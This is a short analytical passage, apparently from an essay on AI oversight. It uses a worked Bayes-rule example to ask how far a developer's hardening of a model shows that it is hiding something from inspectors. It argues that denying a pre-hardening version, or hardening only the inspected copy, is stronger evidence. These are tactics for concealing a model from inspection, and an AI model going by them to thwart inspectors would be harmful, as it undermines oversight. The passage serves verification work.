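Finding that a model has been hardened is weak evidence that its developer is hiding something if honest developers have nearly as much reason to harden their models as dishonest ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of developers are hiding something, and that 80% of them harden their models, compared with 60% of honest developers. Out of 1,000 developers, 80 dishonest ones and 540 honest ones would have hardened models. By Bayes' rule, finding hardening would raise the probability of dishonesty from 10% to only about 13%. Hardening will be even weaker evidence if it becomes standard practice.

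The developer's next step is more informative. An honest developer that hardened its model against thieves can usually give an inspector the version from before the hardening, under secure conditions and at little loss. A developer that denies having such a version when its own records list one is much harder to excuse. So is a developer that hardened only the copy it sent for inspection, because protection against misuse belongs on the copy that people can use or steal.
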